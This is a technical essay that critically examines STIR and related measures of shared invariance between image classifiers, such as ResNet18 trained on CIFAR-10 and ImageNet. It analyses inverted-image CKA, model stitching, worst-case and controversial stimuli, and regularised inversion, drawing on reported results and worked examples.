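In a footnote to his 2022 post, Jones writes that Nanda and colleagues had simultaneously published his group's metric under the name STIR. The two measures are close relatives, but they are not the same. Jones takes the images inverted through the reference model and computes the similarity between the reference and the target on those images:

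$$\mathrm{CKA}\big(m_1(X'),\, m_2(X')\big)$$

This score, which could be called inverted-image CKA, compares two models on one set of inputs, whereas STIR compares one model's responses to two sets. Klabunde and colleagues used the same method when they re-examined the results in 2025, comparing each pair of networks twice, once on the images inverted through each network. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) also describes the method as CKA computed on an inverted dataset.

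Because $m_1(X') \approx m_1(X)$, inverted-image CKA is nearly equal to $\mathrm{CKA}(m_1(X), m_2(X'))$. STIR uses $m_2(X)$ instead of $m_1(X)$, so the two scores agree if the models' representations of the originals differ only by a rotation, a shift or a change of overall scale. Otherwise the scores can differ, as they do in the three-coordinate example. Inverted-image CKA is 0.71 in that example, the same as ordinary CKA, whichever model is the reference. This is because on either set of matched inputs $m_1$ outputs two independent numbers and $m_2$ outputs the first of them. The score does not show that $m_2$ shares every invariance of $m_1$.

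The example is a little unfair to Jones, who wanted to correct for features that occur together, because its coordinates are independent. Suppose instead that $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.8, as ears and tails might, while the coordinates of the seeds remain independent. The scores for large samples are then as follows.

| Score | $x_1$ and $x_2$ independent | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
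| Ordinary CKA | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Inverted-image CKA, reference $m_1$ | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Inverted-image CKA, reference $m_2$ | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| STIR, reference $m_1$, target $m_2$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| STIR, reference $m_2$, target $m_1$ | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The correlation raises ordinary CKA from 0.71 to 0.91. Inverted-image CKA removes this increase when $m_2$ is the reference, because the matched inputs then take $x_2$ from the seed. When $m_1$ is the reference, the increase remains because matching copies both coordinates, which preserves their correlation. STIR also rises, from 0.50 to 0.64, because $x_2$ in the original inputs now partly repeats $x_1$.

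The two scores can also differ when the models have the same invariances. If $m_2$ outputs $(x_1, 3x_2)$, it discards only $x_3$, just as $m_1$ does, and STIR is 1 in both directions. Inverted-image CKA is 0.78, because one model stretches an axis that the other does not. Differences in how the models encode the information they both keep can therefore lower inverted-image CKA, even though these differences have nothing to do with invariance.

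### Can ordinary similarity measure shared invariance?

Nanda and colleagues give three reasons why ordinary similarity scores cannot measure shared invariance. One is that researchers designed these scores to measure correlation between points produced by two different models, after aligning the two sets as far as certain constraints allow. Invariance concerns points produced by the same model, which should coincide.

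A formula may measure more than it was designed to, and STIR itself uses linear CKA. If anything, the argument reveals a weakness in STIR, because linear CKA ignores rotations. Ignoring them makes sense when comparing two networks, since their neurons have no common order. But within one network, each neuron plays the same role for $x$ as for $x'$, so a rotation is a real difference. STIR would be 1 even if the target responded to every matched input with the exact negative of its response to the original.

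Linear CKA subtracts the average representation before measuring similarity, which removes the part that all the representations share. If we instead applied the relative distance that defines $\delta$ to the target model, a large shared part would again make nearly any two images look close.

The paper also argues that observational data cannot in general reveal the effects of interventions. In the three-coordinate example, however, observational data are enough, because the coordinates are independent and this makes the data as informative as a randomised experiment. Linear regression can predict one model's representations from the other's, and the proportion of variance it explains, $R^2$, can serve as a similarity score. Predicting $m_2$ from $m_1$ gives an $R^2$ of 1, and predicting $m_1$ from $m_2$ gives 0.5 because $x_1$ contains no information about $x_2$. These scores equal the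 STIR scores but require no matched inputs.

With a correlation of 0.8, the second figure rises to 0.82, although $m_1$ is as sensitive to $x_2$ as before. Nobody controls which features occur together in photographs, so they are much more like this case, and the argument applies to image networks. But intervening on the inputs is not enough either, since inverted-image CKA uses matched inputs and still gives 0.71 in both directions when the coordinates are independent.

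Nanda and colleagues also argue that existing scores have no direction. This is true of linear CKA, but not of every score. Klabunde and colleagues' 2023 survey lists both regression $R^2$ and projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) as asymmetric. PWCCA finds the combinations of neurons that correlate best across two networks and averages their correlations, weighting each by its importance in the first network. Nanda and colleagues define PWCCA in their appendix, and in their conference slides they more cautiously describe existing scores as "generally not directional".

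An asymmetric formula may still miss the right asymmetry. In the three-coordinate example, PWCCA averages only one correlation, between $x_1$ and itself, so it gives 1 in both directions.

Nanda and colleagues illustrate the direction of shared invariance with the constant model, which by definition shares every other model's invariances. Linear CKA can't express this because subtracting the average from a constant representation leaves only zeros, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. STIR has the same problem with a constant target. Both tables of activations are zero after centring, so the formula gives no number, although the score should be perfect by definition.

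Defining the score as 1 in this case would still leave a problem with targets that are almost constant. Suppose the target outputs a constant plus a billionth of $x_3$, and the reference is $m_1$. In the matched inputs, $x_3$ comes from the seed and is unrelated to its value in the originals. Linear CKA is unaffected by overall scale, so this tiny variation determines the whole score, and STIR is close to 0 even though the target hardly responds to anything. The problem does not arise when the constant model is the reference. Every seed then already matches every original, and a target that responds to its input gets a STIR near 0, as it should.

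The cat example also has this problem when the seeds are noise. Matching against the tail detector never adds ears, so the ear detector outputs 0 for every matched input, and STIR is undefined even though the two detectors plainly disagree. Real networks with hundreds of neurons are very unlikely to give exactly constant output, but a score based on tiny variations in output would be just as hard to interpret.

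### Two networks with different starting weights

Nanda and colleagues compared three pairs of networks on CIFAR-10. The first pair was two ResNet18 copies with standard training that differed only in their starting weights. The second pair also had different starting weights, but both networks had adversarial training against perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 1. The third pair combined one network of each kind. They adjusted noise inputs to match 1,000 images at the penultimate layer and averaged the results over five runs.

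They also checked the scores against the networks' labels. If the target shares the reference's invariances, the two networks should usually assign the same class to a matched input. The last column gives the percentage of matched inputs on which the networks agreed.

| Reference | Target | Ordinary CKA | STIR | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, second copy | Standard, first copy | 0.967 | 0.605 | 52.1% |
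| Standard, first copy | Standard, second copy | 0.967 | 0.562 | 34.7% |
| Adversarial, second copy | Adversarial, first copy | 0.937 | 0.934 | 89.1% |
| Adversarial, first copy | Adversarial, second copy | 0.937 | 0.939 | 90.1% |
| Standard | Adversarial | 0.536 | 0.405 | 14.0% |
| Adversarial | Standard | 0.536 | 0.509 | 55.5% |

Ordinary CKA scores the standard pair slightly higher than the adversarially trained pair, while STIR scores the adversarially trained pair much higher. The reported spread of STIR across runs was at most 0.023, far too small to explain the gap. Ordinary CKA did not vary to three decimal places, so the runs evidently repeated the measurement on the same networks instead of training new ones. The figures therefore describe one pair of each kind, and their spread does not show how much the scores would differ for other pairs.

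The label check supports the contrast. In a related comparison, a standard network classified 95 per cent of ordinary images correctly, so two networks with that accuracy must give the same label to at least 90 per cent of them. On the matched inputs, copies of the standard network gave the same label only about a third to a half of the time.

For the adversarially trained pair, the check also makes it unlikely that the high STIR comes from CKA's indifference to rotations within a single network. The target's final layer assigns fixed roles to its neurons, so rotating or reversing a representation would generally change the label, but the labels agreed about 90 per cent of the time. This agreement does not show that the two networks share all their invariances, because STIR fell below 0.1 even for this pair when Nanda and colleagues chose the matched inputs to make the target disagree as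 much as possible.

The check is less useful for finer distinctions. The two standard copies have similar STIR scores in both directions, but their label agreement differs by 17 percentage points between directions. When the adversarially trained network is the reference and the standard one is the target, STIR is lower than in either direction of the standard pair, yet label agreement is higher. The check also doesn't provide independent evidence about the matched inputs. If images that began as static produce odd responses in the target, both STIR and label agreement will fall.

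Ordinary CKA and STIR together limit what inverted-image CKA could have been on the same inputs. Linear CKA is the cosine of an angle between two tables of similarities, and such angles obey the triangle inequality. For the standard pair, an ordinary CKA of 0.967 corresponds to an angle of about 15 degrees, and a STIR of 0.605 to about 53 degrees. If the matching was nearly exact, inverted-image CKA must therefore lie roughly between 0.4 and 0.8, which is clearly below ordinary CKA but could be well above or below STIR. For the mixed pair, ordinary CKA is so low that the inequality rules out almost nothing.

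### Direction in the mixed pair

For the mixed pair, STIR is 0.509 when the adversarially trained network is the reference and 0.405 when the standard network is. Both of the paper's tables give these values, but one passage in the text swaps the two directions.

STIR is lowest in the table when the standard network is the reference and the adversarially trained network is the target. The two networks gave the same label to 14 per cent of the matched inputs, not far above the 10 per cent expected from random guesses among ten classes. If adversarial training simply added invariances, STIR would be near 1 in this direction, because the adversarially trained network would ignore everything the standard network ignores. The model with more invariances is the better target in the three-coordinate example for the same reason.

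Nanda and colleagues suggest that standard training produces "bad" invariances that an adversarially trained network lacks. If so, adversarial training removes some invariances and adds others, and neither network's set contains the other's. The definition of STIR doesn't guarantee a higher score when the more robust network is the reference, although they present this as something that should hold by construction. We can infer little from a network's robustness to small perturbations about which very different images it also represents alike. The score was nevertheless higher in that direction for all three pairs formed from a standard network and two adversarially trained ones, one of which was trained against a weaker attack. Between those two, STIR was 0.93 with the more robust network as the reference and 0.86 with the less robust one.

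*If you’ve trained one you’ve trained them all* also reports an asymmetric overlap between robust and non-robust networks across many architectures, so the asymmetry is not specific to ResNet18 or STIR.

### Different architectures on ImageNet

Jones and his colleagues found a similar gap between ordinary and controlled similarity among networks of different designs. They compared nine architectures trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On ordinary validation images, linear CKA averaged 0.67 across the pairs. Jones's post describes similarity as "actually quite low" on images inverted through one network of each pair. It shows these scores in a heat map without stating their average, so the size of the drop is less clear than in the ResNet18 experiment.

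The ImageNet result helps with one doubt about that experiment. Jones started from photographs of another class and ran 2,000 steps of gradient descent, so static cannot explain the drop in similarity. But Klabunde and colleagues observed that images inverted through standard networks look almost identical to their seeds. The search makes changes a person can hardly see, and these are enough to move the reference network's representation from that of the seed to that of the original. If the target does not respond to these changes, it will represent the image much as it represents the seed. The low similarity would then reflect the reference network's excessive sensitivity as much as any invariance.

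Their appendix mentions only three modification steps per inverted image. If these were gradient descent steps, their matches may also have been less close than Jones's.

Klabunde and colleagues also tested whether such results depend on linear CKA by adding three other similarity measures, one of which counts how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. On inverted images, all four measures increased with the strength of adversarial training in each of three datasets, although their levels differed.

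A representational similarity score is a poor guide to how networks use their representations. Klabunde and colleagues compared pairs of the most robust ImageNet networks on ordinary images, separating the images that both networks labelled alike from those they labelled differently. Three of the four measures gave higher similarity for the images labelled differently, while the fourth, based on neighbours, gave slightly lower similarity. This is a good reason to report label agreement alongside STIR, as Nanda and colleagues did.

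### Shared invariances and interchangeable representations

Two models can share invariances and still be unable to use each other's representations. Researchers use model stitching to test whether one network can use another's representations. They join the early layers of one network, the front model, to the later layers of another, the end model, with a small trainable layer that can only apply an affine transformation (a linear map plus a constant). If the combined network performs well, they count the two networks as similar.

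Stitching can miss differences between models, much as ordinary CKA can. Athanasiadis and colleagues cite 2025 work by Smith and colleagues in which networks trained to use different visual cues could still be stitched together successfully. They call the ability to exchange representations forward compatibility and the sharing of invariances backward compatibility, and point out that either can exist without the other.

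Stitching can work even when two models have different invariances. Suppose the front model computes $|x|$, the end model computes $x$, and all the training inputs are positive. Their outputs are identical on those inputs, so stitching works perfectly, but only the front model represents 2 and −2 identically. Stitching with an affine layer can also fail when the invariances match. Neither $x$ nor $x^3$ maps two different inputs to the same output, yet no affine transformation turns one function into the other over a range of inputs.

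Athanasiadis and colleagues combine the two requirements by training the joining layer on matched inputs and testing the stitched network on ordinary ones. The front model represents a matched input almost the same way as its original, but the joining layer must learn to reproduce the end model's response to the matched input. If the end model responds differently to the original, the joining layer learns the wrong transformation for ordinary data. In the example with $|x|$, a search from random seeds would match the original 2 with 2 about half the time and with −2 otherwise. The joining layer would have to map the same number to both 2 and −2, and it would minimize squared error by outputting 0 for everything.

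They tried this with ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on a low-resolution set of ten ImageNet classes. When networks relied on different information, it revealed differences that ordinary stitching had missed. Robust and non-robust networks were also less similar than earlier stitching studies had suggested, which is consistent with the mixed pair's low STIR scores.

The method works only if the joining layer is trained on the end model's own responses. Training it on the correct labels would hide the disagreement, because a matched input has nearly the same front-model representation as its original and the same label in the training set.

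## Average, natural-looking and worst-case input pairs

A photograph can have an enormous number of matched inputs, and any experiment tests only a few of them. Two experiments on the same pair of networks could therefore produce different scores because they used different matched inputs. Saying that $m_2$ shares the invariances of $m_1$ could mean that $m_2$ represents the original and the matched input alike in every pair, in typical pairs, or in pairs that resemble natural data.

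### Three claims about the same set

The claim about every pair implies the claims about typical and natural-looking pairs, and a single counterexample refutes it. The claim about typical pairs allows rare exceptions, but what counts as rare depends on the probability distribution chosen over the matched inputs. The claim about natural-looking pairs covers only a tiny part of the set, because almost all possible images look like static.

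Two networks that agree on natural pairs can still disagree on typical ones. Of the hundred photographs in the earlier example, 50 show cats. Suppose one detector responds to tails and another to ears. The tail detector gives the same output for both photographs in 2,454 pairs, and the ear detector also does so in 2,354 (96 per cent) of those pairs. But a search that starts from static and matches the tail detector's output for a photograph never adds ears, so the ear detector gives different outputs for each of the 50 cat photographs and its matched input.

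The reverse can also happen. Suppose the target responds to both tails and collars. A search from static adds a tail but almost never anything like a collar, so the target agrees with the tail detector about every cat that wears no collar. But the target disagrees about two ordinary photographs of cats with tails if only one cat wears a collar.

### Does a search from noise sample at random?

Nanda and colleagues compute STIR on what they call arbitrary IRIs, which they find by inverting from random seeds. They describe this as simulating a random sample of the set of IRIs. The result varies with the seed, but this doesn't make all IRIs equally likely.

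The network with two pixels and one neuron, which outputs $a + b$, shows why. Suppose each pixel ranges from 0 to 4 and the original is $(3, 1)$, so the matched inputs form the line segment from $(0, 4)$ to $(4, 0)$. Gradient descent changes both pixels by the same amount, so it preserves the seed's difference between them. If the seeds are spread evenly over the square of possible images, small differences are more common than large ones. Three quarters of the results then land in the middle half of the segment, compared with half for an even sample of the segment.

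Bruna and Mallat (2018), in *Multiscale Sparse Microcanonical Models*, analysed the same procedure for a different purpose, the synthesis of textures. They compute a list of statistics $\Phi$ from one example $\bar{x}$ and consider every image whose statistics are within $\epsilon$ of the example's:

$$\Omega_\epsilon = \{x : \lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi(\bar{x}) \rVert \le \epsilon\}$$

With $m_1$ in place of $\Phi$, this is the relaxed set of IRIs, except that the tolerance is absolute instead of relative. The uniform distribution over the set has the highest entropy, meaning it is the most spread out. Bruna and Mallat start from Gaussian noise and descend until they reach the set. They state that the resulting distribution is not the maximum-entropy one, but prove that it keeps certain symmetries of $\Phi$. (In the two-pixel example, swapping the pixels changes neither the output nor the distribution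 of results.) *Scattering Spectra Models for Physics* (2023), which applies the algorithm to physical fields, adds that descent does recover the maximum-entropy distribution under appropriate conditions.

The bias can also make the samples too alike. Descent inevitably loses some entropy because it moves noise samples onto a smaller set. Häggbom, Karlsmark and Andén (2024) showed in *Mean-Field Microcanonical Gradient Descent* that it often loses more than necessary, and they reduced this entropy loss by moving several weakly linked samples at once. They worked with financial time series, and neither they nor Bruna and Mallat studied the late layers of a classifier, so the size of the bias in STIR is unknown.

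Even a perfectly uniform sample might not be what an experimenter wants. Almost all of its images would look like static, and "uniform" depends on the units, since an even spread over pixel values is not even over their logarithms. STIR is best read as an estimate of agreement on the inputs that gradient descent reaches from static. Its stability across random seeds shows that the procedure is repeatable, but not that these inputs represent the whole set.

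### Searching for disagreement

To test the claim about every pair, an experimenter can look for counterexamples directly. Nanda and colleagues do this by subtracting a second term from the inversion loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(x') = \lVert m_1(x') - m_1(x)\rVert_2 - \lVert m_2(x') - m_2(x)\rVert_2$$

The first term pulls the reference model's two representations together, and the second pushes the target model's apart. The resulting inputs are called adversarial IRIs, and the STIR computed on them is meant as a worst-case estimate. "Adversarial" here describes the search for inputs, not how the networks were trained. The table gives this worst-case score for the same ResNet18 pairs as before. The last column gives the average distance between the originals and the inputs found by this kind of search.

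| Reference | Target | STIR | Worst-case STIR | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, second copy | Standard, first copy | 0.605 | 0.085 | 8.6 |
| Standard, first copy | Standard, second copy | 0.562 | 0.064 | 8.6 |
| Adversarially trained, second copy | Adversarially trained, first copy | 0.934 | 0.096 | 17.1 |
| Adversarially trained, first copy | Adversarially trained, second copy | 0.939 | 0.078 | 16.2 |
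| Standard | Adversarially trained | 0.405 | 0.054 | 19.3 |
| Adversarially trained | Standard | 0.509 | 0.070 | 7.4 |

Every worst-case score lies between 0.05 and 0.10, including those of the adversarially trained pair, whose ordinary STIR is above 0.93. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the networks share almost no invariances in the worst case. They also consider the worst-case measure too pessimistic for comparing models and use arbitrary IRIs in the rest of their experiments.

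They interpret the distances as a measure of how hard it is to make two networks disagree, and report that this is harder when STIR is high. Their figures don't support this, because the pair with the lowest STIR needed the largest change, 19.3. The distance depends mainly on the target, ranging from 7.4 to 8.6 when the target had standard training and from 16.2 to 19.3 when it had adversarial training. This is expected whatever invariances the networks share, because adversarial training makes a network respond less to small changes.

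### Does the match still hold?

Nanda and colleagues say that inputs found with the adversarial loss are still IRIs by definition, but the loss does not guarantee this. It falls whenever a change moves the target's representation further than the reference's, even if the reference's representations of the two inputs no longer match.

Suppose $m_1$ outputs $x_1$ and $m_2$ outputs $2x_1$. The two models have the same invariances, so the worst-case score should be 1. If the matched input's first coordinate differs from the original's by $u$, the loss is $|u| - 2|u| = -|u|$. Descent therefore makes $|u|$ as large as the permitted range of inputs allows. When the originals and seeds follow the same normal distribution and the range is wide, STIR is $1/\pi$, or about 0.32, even though the models' outputs differ only by a constant factor.

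The same is likely to be possible in real networks, because the target will usually be more sensitive than the reference in some direction. Nanda and colleagues do not report how much mismatch remained in the reference model, so some of the fall from 0.93 to below 0.10 could come from pairs that the reference model no longer represents alike. A safer search would maximise the target's disagreement only among inputs whose relative distance $\delta$ stays below a fixed limit, or at least discard pairs above that limit once the search is finished.

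If the matches did hold, the result would refute the claim about every pair, but it would be weak evidence about typical pairs. Let $m_1$ output $(x_1, x_2)$ and let $m_2$ output $x_1 + 0.01x_3$, where all coordinates have unit variance. With ordinary seeds, STIR is 0.9998, because $x_3$ has a negligible effect on $m_2$'s output. A search that keeps $x_1$ and $x_2$ fixed but sets $x_3$ to 300 or −300 lowers the score to about 0.1. The two models disagree only on inputs that random seeds would practically never produce.

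Classification accuracy has the same gap between the average and the worst case. The standard network in one of Nanda and colleagues' comparisons classified 95 per cent of ordinary images correctly and none of the images that an attack had altered. The attack shows that a small change to nearly any image can cause an error, but few people would conclude that the network had learned nothing about the classes. Likewise, a low worst-case STIR is better evidence of exceptions than of an absence of shared invariance. It doesn't establish that most originals have an exception, because linear CKA gives the most weight to the largest activations, so a few extreme inputs could dominate a batch's score.

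### Controversial stimuli

Nanda and colleagues also call their adversarial IRIs controversial stimuli. In *Controversial Stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) introduced the term for images that two models classify differently. They wanted to find out which of several networks best predicts human judgements. Accurate networks nearly always agree on ordinary test images, so those images can't show which network predicts best. When two models give incompatible answers, a person's answer must be evidence against at least one of them.

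To make an image that model A classifies as a 7 and model B as a 3, Golan and colleagues maximise the score

$$c(x) = \min\{p_A(7 \mid x),\; 1 - p_A(3 \mid x),\; p_B(3 \mid x),\; 1 - p_B(7 \mid x)\}$$

where $p_A(7 \mid x)$ is the probability that the image contains a 7 according to model A. They need four terms because they let each model detect several digits in one image, or none. Suppose A gives 0.9 for a 7 and 0.05 for a 3, while B gives 0.8 for a 3 and 0.1 for a 7. The four terms are 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9, so the score is 0.8. If B also gave 0.9 for a 7, the last term would be 0.1 and the score could be no higher.

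The synthesis starts from random noise and follows the gradient of the score upward. Golan and colleagues replace the minimum with a smooth approximation so that all four terms influence each step. They accept images that score at least 0.75. Some searches fail. If both models assign exactly the same regions of image space to 3 and 7, no controversial image exists for that pair of digits.

They applied this to nine models of handwritten digits and seven models of CIFAR-10 images. When both models in a pair were ordinary classifiers, people usually recognised nothing in the images, although each network was confident of its answer. Some of the digit models were generative, meaning that they had learned what images of each digit look like as well as how to tell the digits apart. When a pair included one of these, the image was almost always a recognisable digit that matched the generative model's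 answer. Thirty people rated 720 controversial digit images and 100 ordinary ones, and 60 people took part in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Over all the images, a generative model best predicted people's ratings of digits, and a model with partly generative training best predicted their ratings of CIFAR-10 images.

That ranking depended on the choice of images, and testing only ordinary ones would have put a different model first. On ordinary digits, the conventional classifiers predicted people's answers better than the generative model did. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, a conventional classifier pretrained on ImageNet predicted them best.

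An adversarial example is an input that a model misclassifies. To construct one, an attacker has to know the true label or assume that a small change leaves it intact. Synthesizing a controversial stimulus, which two models classify differently, requires neither, so the change can be any size. Every controversial stimulus is an adversarial example for at least one of the two models, because they can't both be right. But an adversarial example isn't controversial if both models misclassify it in the same way.

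Controversial stimuli in the original sense have a more basic difference from IRIs: they involve no original image or reference representation to match, and the search manipulates both models' answers. They therefore reveal differences in where two models draw class boundaries, which could exist even if the models had identical invariances. The adversarial loss is closer to an older technique that Golan and colleagues discuss, maximum differentiation competition, which holds one model's response fixed while raising or lowering the other's.

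Researchers have since extended controversial stimuli from labels to distances between representations. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compares six models, with 16 layers each, by the dissimilarities they predict between faces. On random sets of faces, layers from different models made similar predictions. On sets optimised for disagreement, every layer's predictions differed clearly from those of all the other models. Testing only on random faces would therefore have missed most of these differences. However, we can't use a set selected for disagreement to estimate how often the models disagree about faces in general.

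### Regularisers and natural-looking matches

Many researchers have pushed the search in the opposite direction, towards images that people can recognise. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, write the loss in a general form that covers these methods:

$$\mathcal{L}(x') = \frac{\lVert m_1(x') - m_1(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert m_1(x)\rVert_2} + \lambda R(x')$$

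The regulariser $R$ penalises some kinds of image, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A common choice of $R$ includes total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalises static more than smooth images. A related regulariser penalises images that change a lot when blurred. Transformation robustness applies small rotations, rescalings and colour changes to the image before comparing representations, which leaves only patterns that survive these changes. A fourth method takes gradient steps in spatial frequencies instead of individual pixels.

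According to Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues, the choice of regulariser explains an apparent contradiction in earlier work. Feather and colleagues, who used no regulariser, found in 2019 that the late layers of standard networks have invariances people don't share. Others, including Mahendran and Vedaldi, used a regulariser and produced recognisable images from late layers.

To test this, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues inverted 100 images per network in three ways: without a regulariser, with transformation robustness, and with an adversarial regulariser that pushes the result to look different from the original. In place of human judges, they used LPIPS, which uses the activations of image networks to estimate how different two pictures look. Their alignment score is the percentage of matched inputs that are closer, by LPIPS, to the original than to the seed.

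| Dataset and training | Network | No regulariser | Natural-looking | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | ResNet18 | 63.3 | 79.0 | 0.3 |
| | VGG16 | 0.3 | 41.4 | 1.0 |
| | InceptionV3 | 23.3 | 64.8 | 3.0 |
| | DenseNet121 | 82.8 | 86.3 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | ResNet18 | 0.0 | 21.1 | 1.3 |
| | VGG16 | 0.0 | 21.9 | 0.0 |
| | InceptionV3 | 0.0 | 21.9 | 0.3 |
| | DenseNet121 | 0.0 | 26.6 | 0.0 |
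| ImageNet, adversarial | ResNet18 | 42.0 | 46.8 | 0.3 |
| | ResNet50 | 51.0 | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| | VGG16 | 55.5 | 55.5 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet, standard | ResNet18 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 0.0 |
| | ResNet50 | 0.0 | 16.3 | 0.0 |
| | VGG16 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The figures partly support the explanation. For standard networks on CIFAR-10, the regulariser raises alignment from zero to between 21 and 27 per cent. The effect is smaller on ImageNet, where the standard VGG16 stays at zero and the adversarially trained networks hardly change. Many of these differences are also small compared with the spread across the four versions of LPIPS, which is about 35 points for the adversarially trained ResNet50 without a regulariser.

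Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues add that different regularisers can rank models very differently. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, however, the order is the same with the natural-looking regulariser as without one, but the gaps change. ResNet18 leads InceptionV3 by 40 points without a regulariser and by 14 with it.

A natural-looking matched input is weak evidence of shared invariance. The original looks natural and belongs to its own set of IRIs, so a regulariser that pulled the search all the way to the original would give any two networks a perfect score, because the two inputs would be identical. Smoothness and transformation robustness don't use the original directly, but they still favour images that a person or a trained network is likely to handle well. This bias is clearest when the original is noise. The regularised search then fails to reproduce it because the regulariser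 suppresses the fine detail that makes up the noise.

Regularisers can also spoil the match, as Feather and colleagues' strong smoothness penalty did. Another way to obtain natural-looking images is to match several networks at once, as *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* did.

The adversarial regulariser has the opposite bias. It adds the term $R(x') = -\mathrm{LPIPS}(x', x)$, so the search maximises the distance that the alignment score later uses. LPIPS is built on neural networks, so the search may exploit its weaknesses as well as those of the reference model. The human surveys that Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues ran to check LPIPS covered only inputs made without a regulariser. The example images made with the adversarial regulariser look nothing like the originals, so the low scores are not just an artefact of the metric, but how low people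 would score these images has not been measured. Starting the search from a second, fainter kind of noise also gave low scores, at most 4.5 per cent for any network.

They recommend using no regulariser when comparing models, because the adversarial one gives almost every network a score near zero and the natural-looking one strongly favours certain inputs. This is reasonable, since the unregularised scores do separate the networks. But a search with no regulariser is still biased by its seeds and by gradient descent, so the inputs it finds may not be typical of the set.

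### Images far from the original

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, by Tausani and colleagues, introduces Stretch-and-Squeeze, a gradient-free method that explores the edges of a set of invariant images without a second model. The method pushes an image away from the original at a chosen stage (the stretch) while holding one unit's response steady (the squeeze). The unit is usually an output unit for one class, such as "cup".

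In each round, an image generator turns 50 lists of 4,096 numbers into 50 images, and the network processes them. The method ranks one image above another if the first is at least as good on both goals and better on one. If neither image outranks the other, it prefers the one that better preserves the unit's response. The best 30 per cent guide the next round, for up to 500 rounds. Ranking images this way avoids choosing a weight such as $\lambda$, but it doesn't force an exact match. In tests on 77 output units of an adversarially trained ResNet50, the response was on average 34 per cent lower than the response to an image synthesised to excite the unit. Most of the images still excited their unit more than 99.9 per cent of natural photographs did.

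Both parts of the objective matter. When Tausani and colleagues removed the stretch, the images kept the unit's response high but ended up about as far from the original as the random starting images. A search that optimizes only for a match isn't pushed toward the images in the set that are farthest from the original.

They also compared the method with gradient-based metamers, using the same 120 photographs from 12 categories. Six other network architectures, each with standard and adversarial training, then chose a category for every image. Guessing would be right 8 per cent of the time. Each cell below gives the percentage correct for standard observers, then for adversarially trained ones.

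| Network that generated the images | Stage | Metamers | Stretch-and-Squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet50 | Pixels | 99.9 / 98.9 | 39.7 / 22.4 |
| | Middle layer | 93.9 / 88.3 | 47.6 / 25.6 |
| | Late layer | 31.0 / 12.1 | 77.9 / 63.6 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet50 | Pixels | 99.8 / 98.9 | 84.3 / 93.6 |
| | Middle layer | 99.7 / 98.5 | 72.2 / 85.7 |
| | Late layer | 99.4 / 99.0 | 72.1 / 88.8 |

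For the standard network, metamers become harder to recognise at later stages, while Stretch-and-Squeeze images become easier. Other networks therefore appear to share very little of this network's invariance when judged by late-layer metamers alone, but a good deal of it when judged by late-layer Stretch-and-Squeeze images alone.

Tausani and colleagues attribute the contrast to distance, since metamers stay close to the original while Stretch-and-Squeeze moves its images as far away as possible. A metamer matches the original at the chosen stage, so a metamer at the pixel stage is a copy of the photograph, whereas Stretch-and-Squeeze makes the image differ at that stage as much as it can. At the pixel stage, its images were about twice as far from the original as another photograph of the same category.

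Other differences could contribute just as much. A Stretch-and-Squeeze image is much less constrained than a metamer, because it has to preserve only one number rather than reproduce a whole layer. The image generator is also a strong regulariser because it learned from natural pictures. Tausani and colleagues note that their images lack the fine patterns typical of standard networks, which could help explain why other networks recognise them.

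The standard network's metamers are also somewhat doubtful. At the late layer, their average distance from the originals was 357, compared with 385 between two natural photographs of the same category. For the adversarially trained network, the corresponding distances were 8 and 239. If the search was supposed to match the originals at the layer where these distances were measured, the standard network's metamers were hardly matched at all, and their poor recognition is little evidence about its invariances.

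Tausani and colleagues also estimated how many independent directions of variation these sets contain. They generated 500 images at each of the three stages for the adversarially trained network's chickadee output unit. Using a method that allows for curved sets, they estimated between 10 and 30 directions, depending on the stage. Testing every combination of two values per direction would take 1,024 images for 10 directions and more than a billion for 30.

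## Which training choices make networks share invariances

In 2022 Nanda and colleagues used STIR to test which training choices lead two networks to share invariances. They varied the starting weights, training data, architecture and training method. The networks were all small convolutional classifiers of 32-by-32-pixel images, a far narrower range than later studies have compared. Many of the results appear only as heat maps and fitted lines, so the trends are clearer than their sizes.

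### Starting weights and depth

Two ResNet18 copies that had standard training and differed only in their starting weights had a STIR of about 0.6 at the penultimate layer. Nanda and colleagues compared such copies layer by layer, using ResNet18 and VGG16, an older design without shortcut connections. STIR started high in the first layers and declined towards the last with standard training, but stayed high at nearly every layer with adversarial training. The deeper versions of the two designs, ResNet34 and VGG19, showed the same pattern.

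Some of the decline in shared invariance with depth comes from the test itself. An early layer discards little information, so an input that matches the original there must look much like it, and almost any target model will represent the two alike. A late layer discards far more, so matching inputs can look less alike, and the target model can more easily represent them differently.

The same reasoning does not fully explain the flat line for adversarially trained networks. Their late-layer matched inputs also tend to resemble the originals, but the target's training matters too. With an adversarially trained ResNet18 as the reference, STIR was 0.94 for an adversarially trained target and 0.51 for a standard one. If resemblance were enough, the standard target would have scored just as well on those inputs.

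Nanda and colleagues point to a possible parallel in text classifiers. Methods that explain a classifier's predictions after the fact can give quite different explanations for two copies that differ only in their starting weights.

### Different data and growing data

Nanda and colleagues varied the training data by training one ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and another on CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with 100 classes instead of ten. Sharing was again higher in the early layers than in the late ones, and adversarial training raised it substantially at every layer. So two networks can acquire many of the same invariances without training on the same images or classes. But all the originals in this test came from CIFAR-10, and the results might differ for originals from CIFAR-100.

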